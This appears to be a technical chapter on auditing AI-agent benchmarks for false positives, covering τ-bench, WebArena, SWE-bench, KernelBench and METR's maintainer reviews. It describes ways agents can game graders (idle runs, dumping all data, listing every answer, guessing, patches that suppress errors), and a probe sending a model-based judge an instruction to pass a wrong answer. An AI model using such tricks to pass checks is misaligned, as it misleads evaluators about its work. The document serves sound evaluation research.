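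The corrected benchmark therefore still passes an agent that does nothing. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, that agent now scores 46% on it, up from 38% in the original. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the grader got worse, because changing a task's expected outcome from a booking to a refusal adds a task that an idle agent can pass. Zhang and colleagues counted 24 tasks whose correct solution changes nothing. Princeton lists a different set of 24 tasks, which have known faults.

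On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, a copy of the correct solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses per task in this group. Some near-misses may differ from the correct solution only in a lookup, which a state comparison can't detect, and the average doesn't separate these from wrong changes to the database. As with the idle agent, it is disputed whether a missing lookup counts as an error. On the other 89 tasks, the grader rejected the empty run and every near-miss, and accepted the correct solutions.

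τ²-bench's software can already check for expected tool calls and for required information in the agent's messages, but each task specifies which checks count. Keren and colleagues observe that most tasks leave these extra checks out of the main reward. The 24 airline tasks don't score expected calls, and no task in the audit counted the verdict of a model-based judge. The maintainers could therefore make the empty run fail by turning on checks that exist, though they would first have to decide what a correct refusal must include. The audit did not cover the retail or telecom tasks, so it doesn't show whether the 6% of retail tasks that once passed an idle agent still do.

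In OSWorld, the website changes that broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks made scores too low. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the changes lowered the Chrome score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks could lower it. Repairing those tasks would not enable the graders to detect unwanted changes elsewhere on the computer. The assessment dates from 2025, and later versions of OSWorld may grade differently.

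### Running the test and publishing the result

An auditor needs two test agents that make no tool calls. One returns at once without sending a message, and the other sends a message claiming that it has completed the request. Both should run through the same software as real agents, with a fresh environment for each task. The auditor should repeat the runs a few times, in case a grader's verdict varies. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also change settings, so the auditor should record who made each change.

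The auditor then lists every task that either agent passes and sorts the list by cause:

- If a task requires a change and an idle agent passes, the pass is a false positive on any reading. The grader may be checking the wrong thing, or the starting state may already meet its conditions.
- If a task requires no change, the auditor has to decide whether it also requires a lookup or a reply, and record that decision.
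- If a task passes only when the agent claims success, the message influenced the verdict. A text search or a model-based judge has probably accepted the claim as evidence.

A reader can predict many of these passes from the annotations, because an agent that does nothing may pass any task whose correct solution changes nothing. *AgentSuite*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, includes an automated audit that compares each task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules to find mismatches. Running the agents is still worthwhile because it also reveals software faults that don't appear in the annotations.

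The idle agent's pass rate belongs beside those of real agents, with a separate figure for each part of the benchmark. Combining τ-bench's airline and retail tasks would give the idle agent 26 passes out of 165, or 16%, and hide how much worse the problem is in the airline set.

Separate scores for the tasks that an idle agent passes and the tasks that it fails are more useful than subtracting this baseline from an agent's score, because real agents can fail tasks that an idle agent passes. For example, an agent that passes 30 of the 50 original airline tasks (60%) could have passed all 19 of the unsolvable ones but only 11 of the 31 that require a change (35%). With the same total, it could instead have passed 10 of the 19 and 20 of the 31 (65%), but made changes it should not have made on the other nine unsolvable tasks.

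A do-nothing agent's score is also worth publishing when it is zero, but a zero rules out only the simplest grading errors. Zhu and colleagues claim too much when they write, in a sample report for the database-query benchmark BIRD, that a do-nothing agent's score of 0% confirms the rigour of the grading. Zhang and colleagues found that empty runs failed all 72 tasks they tested from TB-Science and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but that the official tests for nine of those tasks accepted output that violated a requirement.

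## Testing text matching with guesses, lists and extra text

An agent that does nothing shows how a grader scores an empty response. When a task asks for an answer, an auditor can also send the grader wrong, evasive or padded replies and see which ones pass. The auditor can write these replies by hand or generate them from the task's data, without running a model.

Suppose the task is to find out from a shipping website how many kilograms the heaviest parcel in today's shipment weighs. The site lists four parcels, of 3.1, 7.8, 12.4 and 5.0 kg, so the reference answer is 12.4. Three common text checks would work as follows:

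- Exact matching passes a reply only if the whole text is "12.4".
- Substring matching passes a reply if "12.4" occurs anywhere in it.
- A check with numeric tolerance extracts a number x from the reply and passes it if |x − a| ≤ t, where a is the reference answer and t is the permitted error. Here it reads the first number in the reply, and t is 0.5.

| Reply | Should it pass? | Exact | Substring | Tolerance |
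|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12.4", after reading the page | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| "It weighs 12.4 kg." | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| "It does not weigh 12.4 kg." | no | fail | pass | pass |
| "3.1, 7.8, 12.4, 5.0" | no | fail | pass | fail |
| "12", guessed without opening the page | no | fail | fail | pass |
| empty | no | fail | fail | fail |

Exact matching produces no false positives here only because the guess was wrong. If the agent had guessed "12.4", all three checks would have passed it, since the text would be identical to an informed answer. The tolerance check rejected the list only because 12.4 didn't come first, and a version that accepted any number in the reply would have passed the list.

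Substring matching is weakest when the expected text is short. A check for "4" passes any reply that contains "14", "2024" or "$40". If the expected text is empty, the check passes every reply, because every text contains the empty string.

Tolerances can also be relative, with the permitted error a percentage of the reference answer. This suits measurements but can be far too loose for other numbers. If the correct answer is the year 2020, a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept any year from 1919 to 2121.

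Even exact matching passes wrong answers if the reference answer is wrong, because it then accepts only replies that repeat the error. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In mathematics and science, where graders mostly compare numbers or fixed strings, unclear instructions caused most of the problems, but more than a quarter came from the evaluation itself, including incorrect reference answers.

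### Returning the whole database in τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that outputs all the data it can access. The agent doesn't change the database, so it passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. It also passes tasks where the correct solution leaves the database unchanged and the required text appears word for word in the database.

| Tasks passed | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
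|---|---|---|
| By doing nothing | 19 (38%) | 7 (6%) |
| Only by returning all the data | 1 (2%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Total | 20 (40%) | 11 (9.6%) |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Zhu and colleagues give 3.6% for the additional retail tasks, probably because they subtracted one rounded total from the other.

Substring matching therefore accounts for only one of the 20 airline passes. It matters more in retail, where it raises the trivial agent's score by more than half. The 40% that Zhu and colleagues describe as an overestimate of performance is the score of an agent built to exploit the grader. A normal agent that answers the customer's question benefits from this fault only if its reply happens to contain the expected text without giving the right answer.

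The test also misses some weak text checks. If a task requires both a booking and a piece of text, an agent that only returns data fails the state comparison, even if the text check is easy to satisfy. To test the text check alone, the auditor has to make the correct booking first and then send the bad reply.

### Calculating a guesser's score

If a question has m possible answers and an agent picks one at random, it passes with probability g = 1/m. For a numeric answer, the probability depends on the range of plausible values and the tolerance. If parcels weigh between 0 and 30 kg and the grader accepts any answer within 0.5 kg of the correct weight, the accepted range is 1 kg wide and a random guess passes about one time in 30. Requiring an exact match to one decimal place would leave 301 possible answers, so the tolerance makes a random guess about ten times as likely to pass.

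Repeated attempts help a guesser if the benchmark counts a task as solved when any attempt passes. If each guess passes with probability g, the probability of at least one pass in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. Guessing also helps an agent that knows some of the answers. If it knows a share s and guesses the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)g.

| Type of answer | Random guess passes | At least one pass in five attempts | Score of an agent that knows 40% and guesses the rest |
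|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 97% | 70% |
| Five options | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| Weight, within 0.5 kg | 3.3% | 16% | 42% |
| Weight, exact to one decimal | 0.3% | 1.7% | 40.2% |

An agent that learns after each attempt whether it passed does better still, because it can rule out the options it has tried. On a five-option question, it is certain to pass by the fifth attempt. Guessing succeeds less often if the benchmark requires every attempt to pass, as τ-bench's pass^k does. A random guesser passes all five of five attempts at a yes/no question only about 3% of the time.

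An agent that doesn't know the answers can sometimes score higher by always giving the same answer than by guessing at random. If the correct answer to 70% of a benchmark's yes/no questions is "yes", an agent that always says "yes" scores 70%, while random guessing scores about 50%. An auditor should calculate both baselines and publish the higher one.

Substring matching lets an agent put several guesses in one reply. If it lists n of the m possible answers, it passes with probability n/m. Requiring several pieces of text helps only if the agent has to find them separately. Requiring two independent answers with five options each reduces a random guesser's chance of passing from 20% to 4%, but if the two answers are details from the same record, the agent may pass by copying a single page that contains both.

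As with the refund task, a lucky guess is a false positive if the task is to find the right answer, not just to give it. Zhu and colleagues count an easily guessed answer as a fault in the grader. No text check can correct this fault, so the benchmark's designers have to ask a question with more possible answers or also check how the agent reached its answer.

### How WebArena checks answers

WebArena checks answers with exact matching, substring matching (which it calls "must include") or a model-based judge. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark built on the same websites, adopted all three methods. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for websites and other software, counts 176 "must include" tasks and 45 "exact match" tasks in WebArena.

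One task in the *WebArena* benchmark (2023) asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The grader checks that the answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so an agent that copied out the entire customer list would pass without matching the phone number to anyone. Zhu and colleagues identify this as a general weakness, since the check ignores irrelevant text around the expected answer.

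They found another fault in tasks that are impossible to complete. One asks for the contact number of a shop whose website doesn't give one. The agent should reply "N/A" or something equivalent, but the model-based judge also accepted an empty reply. As with τ-bench's refusals, an empty reply doesn't give the user the answer, and a crashed agent would also return one.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults overstate performance on WebArena by 1.4% to 5.2%, or about 11 to 42 of the benchmark's 812 tasks if these are percentage points. The paper doesn't say which agents' runs they re-graded to get this range. Its appendix describes the faults and the wrong journey time that the judge accepted, but doesn't explain why the estimate is a range. For KernelBench, the appendix does explain how they generated new tests and applied them to existing code.

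The assessment is inconsistent in other ways too. The main text criticizes WebArena for using a judge without validating its accuracy, but the detailed table gives it a point for that check because the original paper had measured the judge's accuracy. The table also gives a figure of 4.4 for what a do-nothing agent can pass. This is presumably a percentage, which would be about 36 tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, gives the range as 1.6% to 5.2% and calls it a "misestimation", which could include errors in either direction. The examples show that the faults exist, but the range is too poorly documented to use for correcting a score.

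Later audits looked for wrongly rejected runs, so they don't fill the gap. Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 WebArena runs marked as failures should have passed, and *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark.

### What WebArena Verified changed

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow audited all 812 WebArena tasks and produced a corrected edition, *WebArena Verified*. It replaces both substring matching and the model-based judge with exact comparison of structured data. The agent must return a short, fixed-format record stating what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found.

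The grader converts each value to a standard form for its type before comparing it with the expected data. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts these to full month names in lower case, and the answer passes. The grader can therefore accept different spellings without searching free text. A reply that also listed other months would not match the expected data.

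Requiring the agent to state the kind of task prevents another kind of false positive. If a task asked for data, the original grader could pass an agent that only opened the right page. The new grader fails that agent unless it also says that it was retrieving data and returns the correct values.

For impossible tasks, the agent must now choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of "N/A". According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, the old rule could reward agents that gave up after hardly looking. The page names five failure statuses, so a random guess among them would succeed about 20% of the time. An agent that always answers "not found" could do much better if that is the correct status for most of the impossible tasks, so the auditor should also test giving each status as the answer to every task.

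Some questions were too open for exact comparison, so ServiceNow rewrote them. In one example from its *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, a task that asked for the main criticisms of a product now asks for the titles of all the product's reviews with two stars or fewer. The new version is much easier to grade, but it no longer tests whether the agent can recognise a criticism or judge which ones matter.

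ServiceNow reports that the changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent it tested, but gives no such figure for false positives. The new rules should reject lists, negated answers and empty replies, but no one has measured how many passes they would overturn.

*Surfer 2* replaces the text check with a majority vote over five separate verdicts from the same model, GPT-4.1, partly to catch wrong answers that contain the expected text. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks in several languages, still searches for the expected value but rejects a reply that also contains any of the wrong alternatives listed for that task. This catches an agent that names every candidate, provided the designers have listed the wrong ones. It would still pass "It does not weigh 12.4 kg", which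 contains the expected value and none of the listed alternatives.

Some papers also still use WebArena's original checks. *Secure-CUA* (2026) selected 400 WebArena tasks and graded at least 120 of them on the text of the answer, using exact matching, required phrases or a model-based judge. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) took the corrected task wording from WebArena Verified but kept the original text checks. Readers who compare WebArena scores therefore need to know which grader produced each one.

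### Replies to send to the grader

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes requirements for text answers and for model-based judges. Each becomes a test once the auditor chooses a reply that would expose the fault. With the parcel question, the tests could be:

| Requirement | What to send | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accept equivalent expressions | "12,400 grams" | fail |
| Allow redundant words | "It weighs 12.4 kg." | fail |
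| Handle negation | "It does not weigh 12.4 kg." | pass |
| Resist a list of all possible answers | the weights of all the parcels | pass |
| Resist guessing | random answers and the most common answer, on every task | a pass rate well above zero |
| State the required answer format | a correct answer without a label the grader expects, such as "Answer:" | fail, if the task never mentioned the label |
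| Use an accurate and consistent judge | replies that people have already labelled, several times each | verdicts that change or disagree with the labels |
| Use a judge that resists manipulation | a wrong answer followed by an instruction to pass it | pass |

Zhu and colleagues treat a reply that ignores a stated format as a real failure, so a grader is wrong to reject the first two replies only if the task allowed them. The WebArena findings are a reason to add an empty reply and a bare "N/A" to the list. A wrong answer from the same page, such as "7.8", is also useful because it may reveal a tolerance that is too wide.

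Running these tests can correct a score based on documentation. The checklist gives WebArena a point for accepting equivalent expressions because the benchmark expects answers in a standard format. But *AgentOccam* (2024), which describes another web agent, reports a task whose grader looked for "Dec 15th" and rejected "December 15th". Conversely, τ-bench lost its point for negation because its designers hadn't specified how the grader handles it. Running negated replies through the grader would show how many tasks are affected.

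The auditor should also send a correct reply to every task. If the grader rejects that too, its rejection of the bad replies doesn't show whether it can tell correct replies from bad ones. The auditor should report the share of tasks on which each kind of reply passed, in separate columns. These shares are not false-positive rates for real agents, which may rarely list every answer or deny the correct one.

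## Re-testing code that benchmarks had accepted

Auditors can also check a grader against agents' actual submissions. Programming benchmarks suit this well because many publish the accepted code, which anyone can rerun with better tests. Three audits did this for SWE-bench in 2024 and 2025, and their results look hard to reconcile. One attributed 31% of the accepted changes it examined to weak tests, another estimated that about 11% were wrong, and the third lowered the two leading agents' scores by about one percentage point.

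### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each comes from a real issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers resolved with a code change, or patch. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The benchmark withholds the developers' fix (the reference patch), their changes to the project's tests, and two lists of tests for use in grading (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

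- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code because of the bug, and should pass after the fix.
- Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, which shows whether the patch broke something else.

The grading software adds the agent's patch and the developers' new tests to the old code, runs the tests and reads the results from the log. It accepts the patch if every listed test passes. Researchers call an accepted patch "plausible" because it may still be wrong.

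The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, not the project's whole test suite, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that another test file covers.

Many audits use one of two smaller sets, SWE-bench Lite (300 bug-fixing tasks) or SWE-bench Verified (500). OpenAI selected the Verified tasks with the help of 93 software developers, who looked mainly for unclear issues and for tests so specific that they would reject correct patches. That review did more to prevent false negatives than false positives. Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks are still flawed, but they based this on tasks that five leading agents had all failed, which would not reveal weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the developer-written tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that every correct patch passes them but so do some wrong ones.

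### Reading accepted patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined patches from SWE-Agent, a GPT-4 coding agent that led the full SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. The results file listed 286 tasks as resolved, and the researchers kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the issue and the reference patch, then discussed their disagreements.

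| Judgement | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the reference patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference patch | 15 | 6.0% |

The three middle groups add up to 78 patches, or 31.08%, which Aleithan and colleagues attribute to weak tests. Their best-known result, a fall in SWE-Agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, comes from excluding these patches as well as the 82 with leaked solutions. A copied solution can be correct, so accepting it is not a grading error. Brand and Denain don't consider a leaked solution a flaw in the task either, since real bug reports often suggest a fix.

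The fall from 12.47% to 3.97% is also slightly too large because the first figure counts all 286 listed tasks as resolved, while the second counts only the 91 patches that the researchers judged correct and leaves out the 35 without confirming logs. Elsewhere the paper gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which includes those 35. Removing only the 78 patches blamed on weak tests would lower the score by 3.4 percentage points.

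The reference verdicts in this audit came from reading code, and some are open to challenge. A patch that changes a different file from the reference patch may still fix the bug. One example of an incorrect fix also looks doubtful. The issue asked for a way to go through an ordered set backwards in Django, a web framework. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the reference patch reverses the underlying dictionary, while SWE-Agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so the outputs differ. But in Python, reversing a dictionary is shorthand for reversing its keys, so the two patches, as described, should do the same thing. Running them would have shown whether they do.

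In the smaller sets, Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of SWE-Agent's 112 accepted patches in Verified (22%) to be incorrect or incomplete, and 8 of 54 in Lite (15%).

### Adding new tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests. The model read the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project, and chose the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belonged. It wrote 61 versions of the new tests, mostly at settings that encourage variety. The researchers ran these on the reference patch and on the patches that SWE-bench had accepted. If an accepted patch's results differed from the reference patch's, two researchers read the tests and the patches to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate. This audit found the seaborn patch that failed on a value missing only from x.

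The method found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, of which 26 are in Verified and 23 are in Lite, with 13 in both. Some later papers give the Verified figure as 10, but Yu and colleagues report 26 throughout, and their breakdown by project adds up to 26. Ten of the 36 tasks are in Lite but not in Verified, which may be how the smaller figure arose.

The new tests rejected 92 (about 16%) of the 584 patches that SWE-bench had accepted on the 26 Verified tasks, and 170 (28%) of the 599 it had accepted on the 23 Lite tasks. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are not comparable with the 31% in *SWE-Bench+*, which is a share of all the accepted patches examined.

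Yu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test logs. Its software extracts test names and results by matching patterns in the text, and it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a test's description, as the name of a test. Such mistakes had corrupted the lists of required tests in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. A test that is missing from the list can fail without affecting the verdict. Correcting the lists exposed 79 wrong patches among those accepted in Verified and 64 in Lite, though some of these had also failed the new tests.

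The two repairs together overturned 345 passes, 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite. The overturned Verified passes were spread over 45 agents, so each agent lost fewer than four on average, or about 0.75 percentage points. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving the top two agents tied. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite.

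### Comparing a patch's behaviour with the reference

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran all of each project's existing test files on every plausible patch that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. They repeated each such test 20 times on the reference patch to exclude tests with unstable results, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces.

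| Agent | Accepted patches | Rejected by the full test suite | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

In total, the full suite rejected 68 of 877 patches, or 7.8%. Nobody had to write a new test to find them.

The full test suite can still miss errors, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch and the reference patch behave differently. One of their examples comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its Point2D object represents a point in the plane and does not allow imaginary coordinates. When automatic simplification was turned off by setting the option `evaluate` to False, sympy rejected even the point (1, 2) with an error about imaginary coordinates.

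The cause was im, a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With simplification off, im returned an unsimplified expression, which Python treats as true whatever the number is. The reference patch instead checks whether the imaginary part is known to be non-zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluate is False. Both patches accept the point (1, 2), so both pass SWE-bench's tests.

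PatchDiff looks for a difference as follows:

1. It sets aside patches that are identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chains of function calls that lead to the changed code. The first function in a chain that isn't itself part of a test becomes a target. For the sympy patch, this would be the code that creates a point.
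3. It keeps up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code, and collects the surrounding code and examples of how the tests call each target.
4. It gives all this and both patches to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. The model must work out how the patches could affect the target, then write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per target, and can revise failed tests twice.
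5. It discards tests that exercise anything besides the target. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch, keeping a test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

For the sympy patch, the surviving test creates a point with the imaginary coordinate `I` and sets `evaluate` to `False`. The reference patch raises the expected error, but CodeStory's patch creates the point because it suppresses the error without fixing the faulty check.

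PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, since an issue may not specify the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 77 of the 260, and one of the researchers judged each patch by hand, consulting a colleague on unclear cases.

They judged 22 of the 77 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. Half of these fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as the sympy patch did. Six fixed only part of the bug, three made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and two contained plain coding errors. They judged only four to be certainly correct and left the other 51 (66%) undecided.

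One undecided patch, from CodeStory, was for the plotting library matplotlib, which crashed when users saved a figure to a file in a certain format. The patch stops the crash, but a figure loaded from the file loses its connection to the canvas, the object it is drawn on. The canvas remains available with the reference patch, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should.

### Checking the total and converting it

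Wang and colleagues estimated the number of wrong patches by assuming that 28.6% of all 260 differing patches were wrong, as in the sample. That gives about 74. The full test suite had also caught 23 wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to about 97 of 877 patches, or 11%.

The three agents attempted 500 tasks each, so the 97 wrong passes in 1,500 runs inflate the average score by about 6.5 percentage points. The paper's main text gives 6.4, which is the rounded 11.0% multiplied by the average score of 58.5%. The abstract gives 6.2, which doesn't follow from the published counts, so 6.4 is the figure to quote.

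A weighted estimate is slightly higher, at 11.8% of accepted patches instead of 11%. The full suite had already rejected 45 of the 260 differing patches, including 11 in the sample, so only the other 215 need estimating. Of the 66 sampled patches that the suite had not rejected, 11 were wrong. At that rate, about 36 of the 215 would be wrong, and adding the 68 known errors gives 104. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the sampling error, which alone gives a range of about 9% to 14%.

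All of these are false discovery rates. To convert the 11% to a false-positive rate, one also needs the 623 runs that SWE-bench rejected. If all of those were unsuccessful, there were 623 + 97 = 720 unsuccessful runs and the grader passed 97 of them, a false-positive rate of about 13.5%. This depends on three assumptions:

- SWE-bench rejected no correct patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. When its researchers loosened one requirement in tests that looked too strict, most of the failed patches they regraded passed. Passing looser tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct. But if 10% of the 623 rejected patches were correct, the false-positive rate would be 14.7%.
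- The undecided patches are all correct. If they were all wrong, about 270 accepted patches would be wrong and the false-positive rate would be about 30%.
- PatchDiff and the full suite between them noticed every wrong patch. Any that they missed would raise the rate.

The second assumption has by far the largest effect. More labelling would not remove the uncertainty, because the auditors were unsure what the issues required, not what the code did.

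### Why the audits disagree

The same conversion works for the other audits, again assuming that SWE-bench rejected no correct patches:

| Audit | Accepted patches | Wrong among accepted | Inflation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, SWE-Agent, full SWE-bench | 251 | 31% | 3.4 points | 3.7% |
| Aleithan and colleagues, SWE-Agent, Verified | 112 | 22% | 5.0 points | 6.1% |
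| Yu and colleagues, Amazon's agent, Verified | 275 | 2.5% | 1.4 points | 3.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, full test suite, Verified | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points | 9.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with the hand-checked sample, Verified | 877 | 11% | 6.5 points | 13.5% |

The audit with the most alarming headline implies one of the lowest false-positive rates, mainly because its agent succeeded less often. SWE-Agent solved only about one in eight tasks on the full benchmark, while the agents that Wang and colleagues studied solved more than half of theirs.

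The false-positive rate itself seems to have been higher for the stronger agents. If the grader had passed 13.5% of SWE-Agent's unsuccessful runs, it would have accepted about 280 wrong patches, more than the total number it actually accepted. Weaker agents tend to fail in ways that any test catches, which may explain some of the difference. But the audits also used different tasks and standards, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the agents.

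The standard for calling a patch wrong varied widely between studies. Aleithan and colleagues had no category for undecided patches, so they could count a patch as wrong because a reader suspected it was. Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided and counted none of those patches as wrong. Yu and colleagues required both a failing test and the agreement of two reviewers.

The audits also searched for errors differently. Two of them tested OpenHands, though on different sets of tasks. After the repairs by Yu and colleagues, 3 of its 125 accepted patches in Lite failed (2.4%), whereas 19 of 265 in Verified failed when the full test suite was run (7.2%). Yu and colleagues added new tests to SWE-bench's usual selection but did not run the rest of each project's suite. They would therefore have missed many patches that broke an unrelated feature, so their figures are best read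 as a minimum.

None of these audits covers a model from 2026, but weak tests remain a problem in newer benchmarks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a harder benchmark of the same kind, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking possible faults. They set aside 73 tasks because of problems in the tests or grading software, including 32 for insufficient tests.

### GPU kernels tested at one size

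*KernelBench* (2025) tests models on writing GPU kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Its grader runs the new kernel and a reference program on five sets of random numbers and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance. *KernelBench* checked whether five sets were enough by running 100 generated kernels on 100 sets. All 50 kernels that had passed the five tests passed all 100, and all 19 that had returned wrong values failed every time. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned output of the wrong shape.

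That result supports using five random inputs rather than a hundred, but all the inputs for a given operation have the same shape (the same number of rows and columns), and many kernel errors depend on the shape. For example, a kernel might add up a row of numbers in blocks of 256 and ignore any incomplete block at the end. It is always right on rows of 1,024 numbers, which divide into exactly four blocks, so no random values in rows of that length could reveal the error. On rows of 1,000, it adds the first 768 numbers and drops the remaining 232.

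Memory layout causes similar trouble. A computer can store the same matrix row by row or column by column, and a kernel that assumes one order will misread a matrix stored in the other. Zhu and colleagues re-examined another team's published kernels and found that KernelBench, which varied neither shapes nor layouts, overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. That figure is a share of all the kernels, while the false-positive rate is a share of only the incorrect ones, so the false-positive rate must be at least about 31%, and higher unless every kernel was wrong.

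A later re-test found an even larger problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) ran a stricter set of checks on 2,638 generated kernels:

| | Stricter checks pass | Stricter checks fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench passes | 985 | 1,487 | 2,472 |
| KernelBench fails | 14 | 152 | 166 |
| Total | 999 | 1,639 | 2,638 |

If the stricter checks are right, 60% of KernelBench's passes were wrong, and it passed 91% of the incorrect kernels. The 91% would overstate the error rate on ordinary submissions, because an earlier check had already removed the obvious failures that KernelBench catches easily. Tightening the numerical tolerance lowered the number of disputed passes only from 1,487 to 1,263, and 958 of the original 1,487 had failed a check that involves no tolerance.

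Varying the input shape is a more direct remedy. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tried this on 24 kernels, nine of which contained deliberate errors. The new tests rejected those nine and accepted the other 15, but the sample is small and the errors were of known types. Whether a kernel that works at only one size is wrong also depends on the task. A kernel that works only on rows of 1,024 numbers is good enough for someone who uses only that size, but it isn't a general replacement for the operation.

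### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

All the audits so far test whether the code works. A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it, also expect readable code, documentation and new tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

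The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review is weaker evidence against the tests than the often-quoted contrast between 38% and zero suggests. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still include none that were ready about 6% of the time.

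| Problem | Passing patches affected (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |
| Too few new tests | 4 |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 |

Only the patch with a faulty core function is a false positive by the earlier audits' definition, since the others may have done what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took.

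A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

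The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test pass rates on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

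The size of that gap depends heavily on the baseline. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The two gaps together imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%. A sample of 47 leaves the baseline uncertain by some 13 points either way, and METR's intervals don't include that uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these are part of the projects' history. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

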